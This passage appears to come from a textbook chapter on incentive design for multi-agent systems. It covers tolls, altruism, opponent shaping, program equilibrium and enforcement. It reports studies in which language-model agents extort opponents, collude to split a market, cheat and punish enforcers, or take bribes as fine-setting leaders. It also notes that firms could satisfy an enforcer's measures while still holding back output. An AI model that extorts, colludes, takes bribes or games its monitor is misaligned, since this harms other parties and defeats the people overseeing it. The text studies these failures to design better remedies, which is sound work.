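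Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, let agents learn how much to share and tried to steer them towards goals besides welfare, such as lower emissions. Their traffic example has four drivers on a version of Braess's network, where a new link lengthens the average trip from 65 to 80 minutes. Groups that trained to reduce both travel time and inequality had shorter trips than groups that trained to reduce travel time alone.

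They also proved that sharing payoffs has limits. If all agents have the same objective, mixing their payoffs gives the same objective, so sharing can't help drivers agree on a side of the road. In the two-player zero-sum game they studied, no mixture that preserves the total payoff moves learners towards equilibrium. In a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents can't reach some joint policies if sharing must preserve the total, but they can reach any of them if they may also ignore part of their losses.

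A designer who doesn't know in advance which mixture is best can try to infer it from examples. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranks runs of a small orchard game by how well the group withstood disruptions, using measures of consumption, remaining apples, inequality and hunger. It then fits a reward that reproduces the ranking. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own harvest depleted the orchard less often.

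Another approach subtracts penalties from an agent's payoff. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, penalised two small language models for being exploitable, for colluding and for imposing costs on outsiders. They found that such a penalty can have no effect at all. Their training method plays the same game several times and reinforces whatever did better than average. If every attempt $r$ carries the same penalty $P$, then

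$$(u_r - P) - (\bar u - P) = u_r - \bar u,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average payoff, and the penalty cancels out. It has to vary between attempts, according to what the agent did in each. With penalties, the models were safer than the originals in four of five games.

### When altruism makes the outcome worse

A driver who pays for all the delay they cause has the same incentives as one who cares only about the total, and so does an agent with a difference reward. Most people care somewhat about others but more about themselves. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, model this by replacing agent $i$'s cost $C_i$ with

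$$(1-\alpha)\,C_i + \alpha\, C,$$

where $C$ is the total cost and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a complete altruist.

More altruism can lead to a worse equilibrium, as the example of the ten neighbours and their two buses shows. Suppose the expensive bus still costs €100 and the cheap one now costs €6. If everyone is on the expensive bus, a selfish neighbour pays €10 and can save €4 by switching. The others then have the same reason to follow, so all ten end up on the cheap bus. For a neighbour with $\alpha = 1/2$, staying costs $5 + 50 = 55$ and switching alone costs $3 + 53 = 56$, because the group would then pay for both buses. The considerate neighbours therefore stay on the expensive bus and together pay €100 instead of €6.

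The table gives the highest possible price of anarchy when everyone is equally altruistic.

| Game | Selfish ($\alpha = 0$) | Half altruistic ($\alpha = 1/2$) | Fully altruistic ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents who split the cost of what they use | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Congestion games with linear costs | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Utility games, where extra resources add less and less to welfare | 2 | 2 | 2 |
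| Linear congestion games where everyone picks one road from the same set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Altruism helps in the last row only if we leave out equilibria in which agents randomise. With those included, the ratio can come close to 2 however altruistic the agents are. In the first two rows, altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse, but Chen and colleagues also prove bounds on the price of stability that fall as altruism rises. In linear congestion games, the bound is $2/(1+\alpha)$. A group of altruists therefore benefits more than a selfish group from somebody who can get everyone to switch together to a better equilibrium.

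### Steering with recommendations

When a game has several equilibria, information alone can be enough to produce the intended one. The traffic light at the crossing works without fines because obeying it is in each driver's interest. But on Braess's network, a well-informed driver gains nothing by avoiding the link, even if a navigation app recommends it.

Carissimo and colleagues show that a recommender can still steer Q-learners, because the learners' estimates are often wrong. They simulated 100 to 900 drivers on Braess's network for 10,000 rounds. In each round, a central program sent every driver one of $m$ signals, and each driver learned a separate set of travel-time estimates for each signal. The program had access to all these estimates, so it could choose a signal for which the driver's current estimates favored the intended route.

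More signals make this easier. If each signal independently has a 10% chance of leading a driver to the desired route, the program has a 27% chance of finding one that works when it can choose from 3 signals, and a 99.99% chance when it can choose from 93. In the simulations, 93 signals brought the average trip very close to the optimum of 1.5 hours. Drivers did about as well with 3 signals as with none, and worse with random signals than with none.

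The method requires a program that knows what every driver believes, which Carissimo and colleagues call unrealistic. It also has to keep drivers believing that the link is slower than it is. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that the method would fail with learners whose regret vanishes. A company could use the same technique to send drivers past its shops.

### Learners that anticipate other learners

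An ordinary learner A adjusts its policy to raise $u_A(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ as if B's policy would stay the same. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced *LOLA*, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", in which A instead tries to raise

$$u_A(\pi_A,\ \pi_B + \Delta\pi_B).$$

Here $\Delta\pi_B$ is the next adjustment B will learn. A's policy affects B's payoffs and therefore what B learns, so A can take this into account. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners often learned to reward cooperation and answer defection with defection. LOLA needs a model of how the other agent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2022 successor, M-FOS, that shapes opponents without such a model.

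An agent that can teach another to cooperate can also teach it to accept a bad deal. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that hold both players' average payoffs to a fixed relation, such as

$$u_A - 1 = 3(u_B - 1).$$

A gains three times as much over mutual defection as B does. B's best response is to always cooperate, which earns B about 1.91 per round and A about 3.73.

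*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports even more one-sided results between language models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.1, less than the opponent would have earned from mutual defection. The shaping agent cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then reduced it further. No rational opponent would accept 0.1 when it could earn more by defecting, so the result depends on exploiting flaws in how the opponent learns.

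When both sides try to extort, the outcome can be better if they also adapt to each other during play. Two players with the fixed policy above would each get 1, since that is the only way to satisfy both equations. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies agents that also adapt during a game. Training against varied opponents taught them to adapt quickly, which made them easy to extort. When two extortionists then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation during play, and further training reinforced the change. A designer can hope for this only if the two sides have similar abilities.

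### Contracts and programs that read each other

A contract removes the prisoner's dilemma if it makes a defector pay the other player more than 2. With a payment of 3, defecting against a cooperator earns $5 - 3 = 2$, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns $0 + 3 = 3$, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is then the best response in both cases. The contract works only if someone can see who defected and collect the payment. The parties may also use it against outsiders, as two shops would if they signed a contract to keep prices high and so formed a cartel.

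*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) summarises recent work on contracts between AI agents. In one comparison, contracts and mediation were the most effective mechanisms for getting language models to cooperate. Another study found that contracts the models negotiated themselves could improve results. A third showed that, even with contracts, agents achieve less than the maximum possible welfare.

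A program can read another program's code before acting, which people can't do with each other. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 3 each. An owner who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so submitting this program is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*. But the cooperation is fragile, because one extra space in either text makes both programs defect. Tennenholtz also proved a result like the folk theorem, so many other outcomes are possible in equilibrium too.

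Later programs look for a proof of what the other will do. In a 2022 paper, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell compared two designs:

- The first defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.
- The second cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

If both programs can search for long enough, two copies of the first cooperate and two copies of the second defect, even though the second sounds friendlier.

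The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that two copies of the first design both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. The same reasoning shows that two copies of the second design both defect. The first design is also safe from exploitation, since it cooperates only with programs that will provably cooperate with it.

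Each side still has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Nobody can yet prove such things about a large neural network, so these results apply to simple programs and perhaps to written rules that an AI agent must follow.

The ability to commit can create a new conflict. If one driver at the crossing commits to going and the other sees this before deciding, the other's best response is to stop, and the first driver gets 1. So each driver wants to commit first. If both commit without seeing the other's commitment, they crash and get −5 each. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a *commitment race* in 2019. The pressure to commit early also leaves less time to consider whether the commitment is wise. A traffic light, or any other arrangement that both sides accept in advance, avoids the race.

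### Monitoring and sanctions

Experiments with people have shown that punishment can sustain cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a 2000 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players could punish one another, and a 2006 study in which people chose to move to groups with sanctions.

Language models don't reliably respond to such rule changes as people do. In the human experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tried to reproduce, the option to punish raised contributions in the last round by about twelve tokens. It produced no gain among the language models, whatever their size. Being punished in one round had almost no relation to how much a model punished others in the next.

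*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes other failures in studies of older models. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and did slightly better than when they couldn't punish. In another experiment, agents told to be bold and vengeful cheated almost universally in two of ten runs, and they punished the agents who tried to punish cheating.

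Using a separate enforcer has worked better in at least one trial. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms run by language models decide how much of two products to make. Left alone, the firms often divided the market, each specialising in one product. An ordinary program with fixed, published criteria checked for this and other signs of coordination. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspend it. Firms that returned to competing earned credits against later fines.

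Across 90 runs and six pairings of models, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and strong or severe collusion fell from 71% to 24%. A written ban in the firms' instructions left strong or severe collusion at 69%, much as adding reviewers failed to close the gap for AI organisations. The main weakness is that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues judged success by firms' specialisation and market concentration, which the enforcer also monitored. A firm could learn to look competitive on these measures while still holding back output.

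### When enforcement becomes a game of its own

An enforcer that is itself an agent has its own payoff, and the others can try to influence it. Baltaji and Varshney tested this in 4,320 public goods games. In each game, five players each received 10 points per round for 15 rounds and could contribute to a pool. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In some versions, players could also send points to one another, including to the leader.

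With GPT-5.6 Luna in every role, leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fined free riders 7.7 points on average when the free riders offered no payment and 1.8 when they did. Suppose each contributed point returns 0.5 points to every player. A member who keeps all 10 points gains 5, so a fine of 7.7 makes free riding unprofitable. If the member pays 1 point and is fined 1.8, they still gain 2.2, while the other four lose 20 in total.

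The leader is one of those four, and loses 5 in exchange for a payment of 1. But the member has already withheld the contribution when the leader sets the fine, so the leader loses nothing by being lenient until the member withholds again. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first still showed favouritism, fining free riders 2.3 when offered no payment and 0.7 when offered one. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 8.4% under self-interested leaders and by 5.5% under leaders who put the group first.

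Publishing everyone's contributions, fines and offers to the leader can make corruption worse. Under self-interested Luna leaders, it quadrupled offers and cut earnings by another 7.3%. When Baltaji and Varshney added a player who always kept everything and offered the leader one point, disclosure cut earnings by 15.2%. They suggest that the published records showed other members that paying the leader worked. Members had no way to remove the leader, even when they could see the corruption.

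In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups, members hardly ever offered payments, but leaders fined so heavily that they wasted much of what the group earned by cooperating. Disclosure raised earnings by 9.1% under leaders who put the group first, but lowered them by 8.6% when the group included the scripted free rider. All these games had a fixed leader and used the same model in every unscripted role, so groups that mix models might behave differently.

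Before using a remedy, a designer can check for such problems by adding the enforcer to the model as another agent, with its own actions and payoff, and solving the game again. The same check applies to whoever sets a toll, sends recommendations or can change the rules.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the outcome | Remedy to try first | What it requires | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
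| Agents ignore the costs they impose on others | A toll or reward sharing | Knowledge of how large those costs are | Other, worse equilibria may remain or appear |
| Agents can't tell what they contributed to a shared result | Difference rewards | A way to work out the result without each agent | Agents can stay stuck where only a joint switch would help |
| The group is in the worse of several equilibria | A public signal or a coordinated switch | Agents who expect the others to follow it | Agents may race to commit to the equilibrium they each prefer |
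| Agents would cooperate but can't trust one another | Contracts or readable code | Observable actions and enforcement, or proof of which code will run | The parties may cooperate against outsiders |
| Learners ignore their influence on other learners | Opponent shaping | Learners of similar ability | One side extorts the other |
| Learners reach a bad equilibrium and nobody can change their payoffs | Recommendations | Detailed knowledge of what each learner believes | It depends on mistaken beliefs and can serve other ends |
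| Agents gain by breaking a rule | Monitoring and escalating fines | An enforcer with no stake in the result, and fines of the right size | Bribery, excessive fines, or agents who satisfy the measure but not its purpose |
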